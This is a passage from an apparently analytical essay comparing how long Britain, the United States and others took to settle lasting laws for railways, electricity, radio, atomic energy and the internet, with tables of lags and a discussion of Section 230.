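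The Act required rates to be "reasonable and just", banned various kinds of discrimination between customers, and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to hear complaints. Poole and Rosenthal argue that members of Congress voted on railway regulation largely according to their general left-right position, which predicts their votes better than their districts' economic interests do. If so, the number of farmers and merchants with grievances was a poor guide to when Congress would act.

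The Commission assumed that it could replace a rate it found unreasonable with a new one. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that Congress had given it no such power. The Commission could condemn a past rate, but the railway could then charge a slightly different one and wait for the next complaint. Congress fixed this with the Hepburn Act of 1906, which let the Commission set maximum rates that took effect without a court's prior approval. The Commission kept that power for more than seventy years.

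The American settlement on railway rates therefore dates from 1887 if it required only a lasting public body to supervise rates, and from 1906 if that body also had to be able to set them. The later date is better, because people mainly wanted the Commission to set rates, and it could not do so between 1897 and 1906. The table gives both dates, along with those of the other railway settlements, with every lag counted from 1830.

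| Legal problem | Britain | Years | United States (federal) | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of passenger lines | Act of 1840 | 10 | No equivalent in the nineteenth century | – |
| Compulsory signalling and brakes on passenger lines | Act of 1889 | 59 | Partly covered by the Act of 1893 | 63 |
| Equipment and rules to protect railway workers | Act of 1900 | 70 | Safety Appliance Act of 1893 | 63 |
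| General supervision of charges | Act of 1888 | 58 | Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 | 57 |
| Power of a commission to set maximum rates | – | – | Hepburn Act of 1906 | 76 |

Britain's 1840 inspectorate and the American law of 1893 dealt with different dangers, so the gap between them does not show that Britain was much faster. The British Act concerned the safety of the public, while the American one mainly protected the men who coupled freight wagons and climbed on top of them to work the brakes. Britain did not pass an Act letting the Board of Trade make rules about dangerous railway work until 1900, seven years after the American law. The two countries began general supervision of railway charges within a year of each other.

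The main difference between Britain and the United States was in inspection. Parliament had to examine every British railway company before construction could begin, so railways were a national matter from the start, and a small office in London could easily take on checking finished lines too. Congress had no such routine contact with most American companies and left safety to the states, some of which did almost nothing.

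Price regulation was also delayed for different reasons in Britain and the United States. Parliament could legally control charges throughout but was reluctant to disturb shareholders' rights. American states were willing to disturb them from the 1870s, but judges decided how far the states, and later the Commission, could go. In the United States, safety was settled before prices only if the price settlement is dated to 1906, because Congress created a body to supervise rates six years before it passed its first major law on railway safety.

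### Electricity and Britain's Act of 1882

Electricity is best dated from 1882, when Thomas Edison's companies opened central stations that sold current for indoor lamps, at Holborn Viaduct in London in January and at Pearl Street in New York in September. There are several earlier possible dates, even leaving out the telegraph. Michael Faraday demonstrated in 1831 that a moving magnet could generate a current, arc lamps lit some streets in the 1870s, and the town of Godalming, in Surrey, had a small public supply in 1881.

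Parliament passed the Electric Lighting Act on 18 August 1882, after Holborn Viaduct opened and before Pearl Street did. If the lag is measured to the first national rule, Britain's was zero. Parliament acted quickly partly because electricity companies, like gas and water companies, needed permission to dig up streets. Edison's company had avoided this problem at Holborn by running its cables through passages already built into the viaduct. Other companies needed powers from Parliament and were asking for them while the industry was still very small.

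Under the 1882 Act, the Board of Trade could authorise a company to supply electricity to a district. After 21 years the local council could buy the business compulsorily, paying only what the plant and other physical assets were then worth and nothing for the company's customers or expected profits. Parliament had watched railway and gas companies become entrenched local monopolies and was determined not to let electricity companies do the same. Its terms were far less generous than those of 1844, when it had offered railway shareholders 25 years' profits.

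Suppose a company spent £100,000 on a power station and cables, and the council would pay £20,000 for the worn equipment after 21 years. The company had to recover the other £80,000 in that time, about £3,800 a year, before its shareholders made any profit. New investment became less attractive each year. A cable laid in the fifteenth year had only six years to pay for itself, however long it was likely to last.

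Dozens of companies and councils obtained powers under the Act, but very few used them. Holborn Viaduct closed in 1886, and Godalming had already gone back to gas. Historians disagree about how much the Act was to blame. Gas was cheap in Britain, a speculative boom in electric-lighting shares had just collapsed, and engineers had not yet developed a good way to send current over long distances. These problems would have slowed the industry under any law. But investors and engineers complained about the 21-year term, and in 1888 Parliament extended it to 42 years. Construction picked up soon afterwards, helped by better transformers and generators.

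According to Bailey, 21 and 42 years were the usual terms for public works such as turnpikes. Neither figure came from a study of electricity. Parliament already had a standard procedure for new utilities, which shortened the wait for a first rule, but the procedure came with a standard term that did not suit a business whose owners had to spend heavily before they had customers.

The Dutch telephone service also suffered from short concessions. The government treated the telephone as a kind of telegraph, so companies needed a licence under an Act of 1852. In 1884 a court held that this Act gave a company no right to string wires over someone's house. *Exploring the Impact of Government Regulation on Technological Transitions* describes how companies stopped investing in their networks as their concessions ran out. Breakdowns and wrong connections became routine in the 1890s. Amsterdam, Rotterdam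 and The Hague set up municipal services instead, and a separate telephone law followed in 1904, 23 years after commercial service began.

The terms for supplying electricity to a British district were settled in 1888, after a lag of six years. Hardly anyone was willing to supply electricity under the licensing system in the 1882 Act, so the main problem remained unsolved until the 1888 change made the system usable. A literal reading of the 25-year test would give a lag of zero, because the Act's basic procedure, a local franchise from the Board of Trade with an option for the council to buy, survived until the government nationalised electricity in 1948.

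### From local supply to the grid

The arrangement of 1888 created the next problem by encouraging supply within a single town or district. Councils that bought or built power stations were proud of them. By the early 1920s Britain had several hundred separate suppliers, many of them small, using different voltages and frequencies. London alone had about ten frequencies. Large stations could by then generate power much more cheaply, but a town could not easily buy from its neighbour if their systems did not match.

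The First World War made the waste obvious, because munitions factories needed more power than many local suppliers could provide. In 1919 Parliament created the Electricity Commissioners to reorganise the industry by region, but the House of Lords removed the compulsory powers from the bill, so the Commissioners could only use persuasion. Most suppliers preferred to remain independent. As with the aviation Act of 1911, the government had recognised the problem before Parliament could agree on an answer.

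The Electricity (Supply) Act of December 1926 created a public body, the Central Electricity Board, to build a national network of high-voltage lines, known as the grid. The Board chose the most efficient stations, told their owners when to run them, bought the power and sold it to local suppliers. It also paid to convert areas with non-standard frequencies. The companies and councils kept their stations and customers. This compromise allowed a Conservative government to pass the Act, although some of its own supporters called it socialism.

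The Act of 1926 is a more reasonable date for the settlement than the nationalising Act of 1947, which makes the lag 44 years from Holborn Viaduct rather than 65. On a strict reading the 1926 Act fails the 25-year test, because nationalisation replaced the Board in 1948 and took over the stations the Act had left with their owners. But the legal problem was how to link separate suppliers, and the method of 1926 was still in use in 1951, when a public authority still owned the grid and decided which stations ran. The lag is long partly because it is counted from 1882. Engineers could not cheaply send large amounts of power between towns until around the turn of the century, so there was little reason to connect them earlier.

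### State and federal regulation in America

American electricity companies dealt first with city councils, which controlled the streets. Edison needed the consent of New York's aldermen to lay cables for his Pearl Street power station. Councils often gave several companies the right to supply the same area, hoping that competition would keep prices down, but the companies tended to merge, much as Morrison had expected railways to reach agreements with their rivals. Some councillors also sold their votes.

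In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, proposed that states regulate prices and in return protect companies from competitors. Most of his colleagues disliked the idea. But many cities were thinking of running their own power stations, and regulation by a state commission came to seem better to them than city competition. Reformers also wanted commissions, because they distrusted city politicians and hoped that experts would set fairer prices. Massachusetts had regulated electricity through a commission since 1887, but most other states had not copied it. In 1907 New York and Wisconsin gave commissions broad powers over electricity companies, and around thirty states followed within a decade.

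On this count the lag from Pearl Street is 25 years, and the settlement easily passes the test, since state commissions still regulate electricity companies. The states already had a model, because they had been using commissions for railways since the middle of the nineteenth century. Wisconsin gave its railway commission authority over electricity. The delay came mostly because cities were unwilling to give up their powers and companies preferred dealing with councils until councils threatened to become competitors.

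As companies built longer power lines, state commissions met the same limit as they had with railways. A Rhode Island company sold power to a supplier in Attleboro, Massachusetts, at a price that no longer covered its costs, and Rhode Island's commission approved an increase. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no authority to approve it, because only Congress could regulate wholesale sales across a state border. Massachusetts could not regulate the Rhode Island seller's price either, so neither state could set the price.

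The Wabash decision had led to a federal law in less than four months, but this time Congress took eight years. Interstate sales were a small part of the electricity business in 1927, whereas interstate freight had been central to the railways in 1886. The electricity companies also had more to lose from federal attention. Holding companies, which owned shares in other companies, often through several layers, had come to control much of the industry. An investor at the top could control many local suppliers with little capital, and could charge them high fees that no single state could examine. The Federal Trade Commission began a long investigation in 1928. Insull's group of holding companies collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small investors.

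President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Public Utility Act on 26 August 1935, after the companies fought it with one of the largest lobbying campaigns that Congress had seen. A Senate inquiry found that the companies had sent members thousands of telegrams in other people's names without their consent. The first part of the Act, the Public Utility Holding Company Act, required the larger groups to simplify their structure and in most cases to limit themselves to a single connected system. The second part extended the Federal Power Act to wholesale sales and transmission between states, which closed the gap that the Attleboro case had opened.

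Congress passed both laws 53 years after Pearl Street opened, but the problems they addressed were much more recent. Federal control of wholesale prices came eight years after a Supreme Court ruling made it necessary. Congress repealed the Holding Company Act in 2005, seventy years after passing it. The Federal Power Act is still in force, and state commissions still regulate most of what households pay.

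## Radio and nuclear energy

Congress passed a lasting law on broadcasting seven years after regular broadcasts began in America, and it put atomic energy under a civilian commission eight years after the discovery of fission. These lags are much shorter than those for railways or electricity, but each covers only one legal problem. American radio law took 31 years if the count starts with Marconi, and the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons came 32 years after the discovery of fission.

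### Wireless telegraphy

Guglielmo Marconi applied for a British patent on wireless telegraphy on 2 June 1896, and the Patent Office accepted it thirteen months later, according to the reprint in Fahie's *A History of Wireless Telegraphy* (1901). *The early life of Guglielmo Marconi 1874-1895*, from Oxford's Museum of the History of Science, mentions an earlier filing in March 1896 and dates his company to July 1897. Heinrich Hertz had produced radio waves in his laboratory by 1888, but he was testing a theory of physics and had no plans to send messages. So 1896 is a fair date for the invention, and 1897 for the start of commercial use.

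Britain's Wireless Telegraphy Act became law on 15 August 1904 and required anyone setting up or working a wireless station to have a licence from the Postmaster General. New Zealand had passed such a law in 1903, although Electronics Notes' *First Ham Radio Licenses Issued* calls the British one probably the first in the world. Parliament meant the Act to expire on 31 July 1906 but kept extending it a year at a time. In March 1925 the Postmaster General was still discussing it as existing law, according to Hansard (1925), so the Electronics Notes article must be mistaken in saying that an Act of 1924 replaced it. The statute that did replace it, reproduced in PacLII's *An Act to amend the law relating to wireless telegraphy* (1949), had to keep the Acts of 1904 to 1926 in force for a transitional period. The 1904 Act therefore lasted 45 years, which easily meets the 25-year test, and the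 British lag is eight years.

The Post Office already had a monopoly on the inland telegraph, so ministers could treat wireless as another form of telegraph. They also expected an international agreement and needed power over private stations to carry it out. Marconi's company had told its operators not to exchange messages with ships that used rival equipment, and in August 1903 several governments met in Berlin to discuss this. The convention they signed there in November 1906 required coastal stations to accept messages from ships regardless of which system the ships used.

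Congress took longer. The first American radio law, the Wireless Ship Act of 24 June 1910 (reprinted in Kahn 1984, *Documents of American Broadcasting*), required ocean-going steamers with fifty or more people aboard to carry a radio set that could reach a hundred miles and a skilled operator. The Radio Act of 13 August 1912 made it illegal to transmit across state lines without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor.

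One reason for the 1912 Radio Act, according to Kahn, was that the United States had to honour the agreements made in Berlin and later in London. The Senate had approved the Berlin convention twelve days before the *Titanic* sank on 15 April, four months before the Act became law. People often credit the Act to the sinking, which may well have hurried it, but Congress would have needed something like it anyway. The law that most clearly followed from the disaster was that of 23 July 1912, which required ships to carry two operators and a reserve power supply.

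### Broadcasting and interference

When two nearby stations transmit on the same frequency, a listener hears both at once, and a slight difference in frequency can produce a loud whistle. This gave station owners an unusual interest in regulation. A railway could profit for decades from overcharging a town, but a broadcaster lost its audience whenever a rival moved onto its channel. Better equipment did not solve the problem, because a station that raised its power drowned out its neighbours, who could then raise theirs.

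The US Navy had complained for years before 1920 about amateurs who blocked its signals, and the amateurs complained about the Navy's operators, but few people were listening to radio. That changed after 2 November 1920, when Westinghouse opened station KDKA in Pittsburgh with the results of the presidential election. A Detroit newspaper had started a station that August, so the starting year is 1920 either way. According to Kahn, fewer than fifty stations had joined KDKA by the end of 1921, but there were more than 500 a year later, and for the first two years they all had to share two or three wavelengths.

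Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, called a national radio conference in 1922. Everyone who attended agreed that the 1912 Act was inadequate, and Representative Wallace White introduced a bill that year. It had taken two years to recognize the problem and would take five more to respond to it.

Hoover's success in managing without a law partly caused the delay. In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that he could not refuse a licence to a qualified applicant but could choose the applicant's wavelength. He opened more frequencies, stations mostly kept to the ones he assigned, and Congress lost interest. An article from the Hoover Institution quotes his later complaint that the success of this voluntary system had made legislation harder to get. By November 1925 all 89 broadcasting frequencies were so crowded that he stopped authorising new stations.

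On 16 April 1926 a federal court in Illinois ruled, in a case against the Zenith company, that Hoover had no power to hold a station to a particular channel or schedule. Hoover asked the Justice Department what powers he did have. William Donovan, the Acting Attorney General, replied on 8 July that he had to license every qualified applicant and could not control hours or power, or stop a station from using other wavelengths. Donovan described broadcasting as "almost entirely developed since the passage of the 1912 Act" and recommended a new law. About 200 stations then came on the air, and existing ones changed frequency and raised their power as they liked. More than 700 stations had to share 89 channels, an average of about eight per channel.

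President Coolidge signed the Radio Act on 23 February 1927, ten months after the Zenith ruling. The act created a Federal Radio Commission that could assign frequencies, limit power and refuse licences, according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Zenith ruling made the matter urgent, but the House had passed a bill a month earlier. The Senate passed a different bill on 2 July, and most of the remaining delay came from the quarrel over whether the Commerce Department or an independent commission should be in charge.

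The Commission was supposed to hand most of its work to the Commerce Department after a year, but Congress kept extending its life. In the Communications Act of 1934, Congress made the arrangement permanent under a new body, the Federal Communications Commission. But the settlement dates from 1927, because the 1934 Act re-enacted the whole of the 1927 Act (Hazlett 2014, *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*), and the 1927 rules still governed the airwaves ninety years later (Hazlett 2017, *Herbert Hoover's Radio Malware Turns 90*).

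That is 31 years after Marconi's patent application and seven years after KDKA. The longer figure measures how long it took for American radio as a whole to get a lasting law. The shorter one is better for broadcasting, because nobody in 1896 needed to divide frequencies among hundreds of stations. But using it is fair only if the count also restarts for other technologies when people find a major new use for them. For example, counting the electricity grid from the first commercial long-distance transmission, in the 1890s, would cut its British lag from 44 years to roughly 30.

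Even the seven-year settlement was partly out of date. Kahn points out that the 1927 Act was vague about networks and advertising, which were already taking over the industry, and that Congress fixed neither gap in 1934.

Britain avoided the American chaos because the Postmaster General could already refuse licences. Both countries had inherited a licensing law from the age of wireless telegraphy, but only Britain's was broad enough to cover broadcasting. In 1922 the Post Office licensed a single British Broadcasting Company, owned by radio manufacturers, and on 1 January 1927 a public corporation with a royal charter replaced it. The British lag is also seven years if it is counted from the first experimental broadcasts in 1920.

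### Coase and the case for auctions

The best-known criticism of the American settlement is that Congress acted quickly and got it wrong. In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), Ronald Coase, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, accepted that stations needed exclusive frequencies but saw no need for a government body to choose who got them. Nearly everything people want is scarce. If one person grew wheat on a field while another parked cars on it, they would also interfere with each other, and the law prevents this by giving the field an owner who can sell it. Coase wanted to do the same with frequencies. In a passage reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), he lists the police, taxi firms, oil companies and film studios among the possible users, and argues that prices are especially useful for choosing among such different ones.

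Suppose a broadcaster would make $30,000 a year from a frequency and a taxi company would make $50,000. If the broadcaster owns the frequency, the taxi company can offer $40,000 a year for it, and both are better off. If the taxi company owns it, the broadcaster can't offer enough to get it. The taxi company ends up using the frequency in both cases, provided bargaining costs little. Under the 1927 Act, the Commission might give the frequency to the broadcaster for free and reserve it for broadcasting. The taxi company could not then buy it, and the frequency would earn $20,000 a year less than it could.

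Hazlett later showed that Coase was wrong about the history when he said Congress had misunderstood the economics. In November 1926, in *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves*, an Illinois judge had dealt with interference by a method Coase would have liked. He ordered a newer station to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from an older one, on the principle that the first user of a frequency acquires a right to it. Hazlett argues that Congress understood this alternative and rejected it for selfish reasons. Established broadcasters got protection from new competitors, and politicians got influence over a powerful medium. On his account, Hoover may even have let the chaos of 1926 develop, since he neither appealed the Zenith ruling nor tried very hard to keep the voluntary system going.

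Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, agree that lawmakers knew about property rights but think Congress had a better reason for rejecting them. Congressmen repeatedly said that a few companies might buy up the stations and control what Americans heard. Nobody could start a station to compete with a monopoly once all the frequencies had owners, although anyone could start a competing newspaper. The 1927 Act also limited foreigners to a fifth of a broadcasting company's voting stock. Existing broadcasters had no reason to want that rule, since it reduced the number of potential buyers for their stations.

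The order of events favours Moss and Fein on one point. In early July 1926, four months before *Oak Leaves*, House and Senate negotiators had proposed that every licensee sign away any claim to own a frequency. The case may have hurried Congress, but the objection to private ownership can't have originated with it. Lawmakers did not prevent concentration, though, whatever they intended. According to the University of Vermont's *The Invention of Broadcasting*, large companies had asked for regulation, the new system then forced most small and non-profit stations off the air, and two networks, NBC and CBS, came to dominate American radio within ten years.

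Policy experts mocked Coase's proposal and the industry opposed it, according to *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*. Until 1981 the government held hearings to decide which rival applicant would best serve the public, as Hazlett recounts in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum*. Congress then allowed lotteries. People with no intention of running a telephone company entered and sold what they won. In 1989 one group reportedly got $41 million for the right to provide mobile service on Cape Cod. Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and the Commission held the first in July 1994, 35 years after Coase's article and 67 after the Radio Act.

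Auctions changed how the Commission picks licensees but did not end its control. It still issues licences for limited periods and decides much of what people may do with each band, so the settlement of 1927 has survived. If Coase was right, the settlement has done more harm by lasting so long. Had Congress waited, it might have seen how courts developed the *Oak Leaves* principle before it ruled out ownership of frequencies, though listeners would have had to put up with interference in the meantime.

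### National control of atomic energy

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, six years and seven months after the barium finding, and destroyed Hiroshima with another on 6 August. If research had moved ten times as fast, the time from the finding to the test would have been about eight months.

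Some scientists had seen the danger before anyone could build a bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret, and he warned the American government. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on the lessons of this history. In one of them, Katja Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success. His efforts did not lead to public legislation, because the government ran the bomb project in secret and most members of Congress knew nothing about it. President Truman asked Congress for a law on 3 October 1945, eight weeks after Hiroshima.

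Nearly everyone in Congress agreed that the government should keep control of atomic energy, but they disagreed about which part of the government should have it. The first bill would have given military officers a large role. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it, and Senator Brien McMahon offered a bill for a civilian commission instead. Truman signed McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946. Britain's Atomic Energy Act, which put atomic energy under the Minister of Supply, followed on 6 November.

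Both countries thus had national control eight years after the discovery of fission. As with radio, the lag depends on the starting date. The American lag is four years if measured from Enrico Fermi's 1942 reactor, and one year if measured from the bombing of Hiroshima.

The US Act of 1946 gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of nearly all fissile material and of the plants that made it. Private companies could work for the Commission as contractors but could not own a reactor. The Act passes the 25-year test for weapons, so 1946 is a good date for that settlement. In 1971 the Commission still existed and a civilian agency still made the country's nuclear weapons, as one does today. The Act fails the test for nuclear power because Congress rewrote it in August 1954 to let companies build and own reactors under licence. In 1964 Congress let them own the fuel as well. Unlike the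 reorganisations of American aviation law, the 1954 change reversed the central rule about who could own a reactor.

The 1954 licensing system for American nuclear power is still in force, so the settlement came sixteen years after the discovery of fission and more than three years before the Shippingport plant began selling electricity. Measured from first commercial use, the lag is negative, as it was for some early aviation laws.

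Under the 1954 Act, the same Commission had to promote nuclear power and protect people from it. Critics complained that it neglected safety to help the industry. In October 1974 Congress passed a law that abolished the Commission and gave its licensing and safety work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened on 19 January 1975. That was 37 years after the discovery of fission and 21 years after Congress let companies own reactors.

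Legislating quickly in 1946 had another drawback. The Act's secrecy rules stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information with Britain, even though British scientists had helped to build the bomb and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to continue the partnership. Most members of Congress did not know about that agreement when they voted. Britain developed its own bomb, and Congress did not fully reopen cooperation until 1958.

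### The international settlement

American officials also tried for an international settlement in 1946. In March a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own or manage the world's uranium and every dangerous stage of production. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed, presented a modified version to the United Nations on 14 June, adding that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first.

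Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe blame the plan's failure on the early Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, while Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet government saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The order of the steps alone gave it reason to think so, since Soviet scientists would have had to stop work on a bomb while the Americans kept both their bombs and the knowledge of how to make more. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

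The International Atomic Energy Agency began in July 1957, nineteen years after the discovery of fission. It promoted civilian nuclear technology and inspected materials to check that nobody was diverting them to weapons, but at first it could inspect only where governments had agreed. No general rule barred countries from building a bomb until the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force on 5 March 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and had to accept the Agency's inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament in good faith.

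The international lag is 32 years if we subtract the calendar years, or a little over 31 if we count months. By 1970 five countries had nuclear weapons, and the usual estimates put the world's stockpile at nearly 40,000 warheads. The treaty recognised all five as nuclear powers and limited the spread of weapons to other countries.

| Legal problem | Counted from | Settlement | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
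| Licensing of wireless stations in Britain | Marconi's application, 1896 | Act of 1904 | 8 |
| Division of frequencies in the US | Marconi's application, 1896 | Act of 1927 | 31 |
| Division of frequencies in the US | KDKA, 1920 | Act of 1927 | 7 |
| Government control of US nuclear weapons | Fission, 1938 | Act of 1946 | 8 |
| Licensing of private US reactors | Fission, 1938 | Act of 1954 | 16 |
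| Separate US regulator for nuclear safety | Fission, 1938 | Commission of 1975 | 37 |
| Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons | Fission, 1938 | Treaty in force, 1970 | 32 |

The treaty required its members to meet after 25 years and decide whether to keep it. They extended it indefinitely in May 1995, almost exactly 25 years after it took effect, so it passes the test used here.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is now in worse condition than that suggests. Its 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The American delegation insisted on a passage saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference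 president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", though delegates still expressed general support for the treaty.

In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) thinks the conference deadlocked over one regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and that future conferences should avoid concentrating on such issues. But Viet said delegates had difficulty with more than one section, and in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) finds continuing divisions over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses.

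States remain bound by the treaty after a failed conference, but they can withdraw with only three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that members of Iran's parliament debated leaving in November 2026. Ten days later, RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) quoted a senior member as saying that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the authorities.

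### Why some of the settlements were fast

Visible danger explains how quickly governments recognised the need for atomic law. After Hiroshima nobody had to persuade Congress that the subject mattered, just as nobody had to persuade Parliament that brakes mattered after the Armagh railway disaster. But the danger was equally visible to the diplomats who failed to agree on the Baruch Plan. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is better evidence for this explanation, since within ten months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban most nuclear tests. Even then, the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not come into force until more than six years after the test ban. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb out of other hands. If so, the fact that both sides shared the danger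 mattered more than how visible it was.

War had mixed effects. A government at war can take control of a technology almost at once, but it still has to decide on the rules for peacetime. During the First World War the US government closed amateur radio stations, but afterwards it went back to the law of 1912. In Britain that war helped delay a lasting aviation law until 1920. The Second World War got the bomb built in a few years and left the US government with laboratories, factories and secrecy rules that Congress could pass to a new commission, but the rivalry after 1945 made international rules harder to agree.

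State ownership best explains the national laws of 1946. No shareholders stood to lose from the American Act, and no company had built a reactor for itself. Congress mainly had to decide which officials would run what the government already owned. After private companies came in after 1954, safety regulation took two more decades to settle. But state ownership can also protect the state from regulation. In October 1957 a reactor run by the British government's Atomic Energy Authority at Windscale caught fire and spread radioactive material over the surrounding countryside. Parliament responded in 1959 with a law that required reactors to be licensed, but it exempted the Authority's reactors.

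None of these explanations works for the Radio Act of 1927. Private companies owned most of the stations, the country was at peace, and interference with entertainment broadcasts killed nobody. As with the atomic law of 1946, hardly anyone with the power to block the Act stood to lose much from it. The largest broadcasters wanted someone to assign frequencies, and the small stations that lost theirs had little influence. For much the same reason, British railways accepted safety inspectors long before they accepted price controls.

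## The internet and the first AI laws

Like atomic energy, the internet began as an American military project, but the government let private companies take it over in the 1990s. Nearly all the laws written for it date from then or later. Governments responded faster to generative AI, issuing the first orders within months of ChatGPT's release, though some of those orders are no longer in force.

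### Starting dates for the internet

On 29 October 1969 a student in Los Angeles sent the first message over ARPANET, which linked computers at universities and laboratories working for the Defense Department. On 1 January 1983 the network switched to TCP/IP, a common set of rules that lets separate networks exchange data, and many engineers treat that as the start of the internet. In August 1991 Tim Berners-Lee, a British computer scientist at the CERN physics laboratory near Geneva, announced the World Wide Web to the public. These dates span 22 years, longer than Britain took to reach an institutional settlement for aviation.

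For most legal problems, 1991 is the best of the three starting dates. ARPANET's users were mainly researchers on government contracts, who had little occasion to use it to defraud or defame people. Even in 1991, the National Science Foundation, which ran the main American backbone, did not allow ordinary commercial traffic on it. Private networks replaced that backbone in April 1995, so a count from unrestricted commercial use could start four years later.

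The dispute behind the first major American internet law arose on the message boards of Prodigy, a dial-up service, not on the web. Prodigy's staff removed offensive posts, and in May 1995 a New York court held that this made the company a publisher, responsible for an anonymous post that accused a brokerage firm of fraud. CompuServe, a rival that did not check posts, had won a similar case in 1991. The technology writer Doctorow (2026), in *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever*, recalls that most services then decided to remove nothing, while a few removed anything that might offend anyone.

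Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which President Clinton signed on 8 February 1996, less than nine months after the Prodigy ruling. Under Section 230, a service is not the "publisher or speaker" of what its users post, and it keeps that protection if it takes down posts it considers offensive. The user who wrote the post is still liable. Most of the public argument over the Act was about its ban on showing indecent material to children, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1997. Section 230 has now lasted thirty years.

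The table sets it beside the other candidates for a settlement.

| Candidate settlement | Year | Years from 1969 | Years from 1983 | Years from 1991 | Reaches 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 230 | 1996 | 27 | 13 | 5 | 2021 |
| ICANN | 1998 | 29 | 15 | 7 | 2023 |
| EU e-commerce directive | 2000 | 31 | 17 | 9 | 2025 |
| British e-commerce regulations | 2002 | 33 | 19 | 11 | 2027 |
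| EU data protection regulation applies | 2018 | 49 | 35 | 27 | 2043 |
| EU Digital Services Act | 2022 | 53 | 39 | 31 | 2047 |
| British Online Safety Act | 2023 | 54 | 40 | 32 | 2048 |

ICANN differs from the other cases because no legislature created it. Computers on the internet need consistent records of which machine a name such as example.org refers to, and for years a computer scientist in California, Jon Postel, supervised the central records under a government contract. In 1998 the Commerce Department arranged for a private non-profit corporation, ICANN, to take over. It governs through contracts with the companies that run and sell names. The American government gave up its supervisory contract in 2016, but ICANN still does the same job in the same way, so the arrangement passes the 25-year test as interpreted for American aviation.

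The European directive of 2000 protected a company that hosted other people's material until it learned that something was unlawful, after which it had to remove it promptly. The Digital Services Act moved those clauses out of the directive and into its own text almost unchanged, and added new duties. The heaviest fall on the largest platforms, which must assess the risks their services create and pay for independent audits. The settlement date for hosting in the EU remains 2000, just as the date for radio stayed the same when Congress did much the same to the Radio Act in 1934. Britain's regulations of 2002, which carried out the directive, outlasted British membership of the EU, but they won't be 25 years old until August 2027.

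The settlement on privacy is harder to date. The EU's 2018 data protection regulation replaced a 1995 directive and kept its main principles and national supervisory authorities. If the directive counts as the settlement, it came four years after the web opened to the public. But the legislators of 1995 were mostly thinking of records that companies and public offices kept on their own computers, so the directive, as applied to the web, was law inherited from an earlier technology.

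### Whether the internet is settled

Section 230 is the best evidence that the lag has been shrinking. It passed the test in 2021, and a later repeal would not undo that. Many businesses and hobbyists have relied on it. Doctorow argues that the hobbyists need it most. A large company can hire moderators and lawyers, but someone who runs a mailing list for a small arts group cannot find out whether one member's accusation against another is true.

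Senators from both parties are among those trying to repeal Section 230. The US Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), sponsored by five Republicans and five Democrats, would repeal it two years after enactment. The repeal is meant to let people harmed online sue the companies, according to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025). Durbin repeated the call in March 2026, after juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable under consumer protection law, according to MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026). But the bill went to a committee on the day Graham introduced it, and Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546* lists no later action. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Section 230 was still law at the start of December 2026.

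The office of Congresswoman Harriet Hageman, who sponsored a House bill with a similar aim, argued that technology "will always outpace the speed of the federal government" and that Congress should have given the section an expiry date in 1996. This is an unusual use of the pacing problem, because the law came early. Congress acted within nine months of the court ruling, when hardly anyone could have foreseen social media, and critics complain that it has kept the law for too long.

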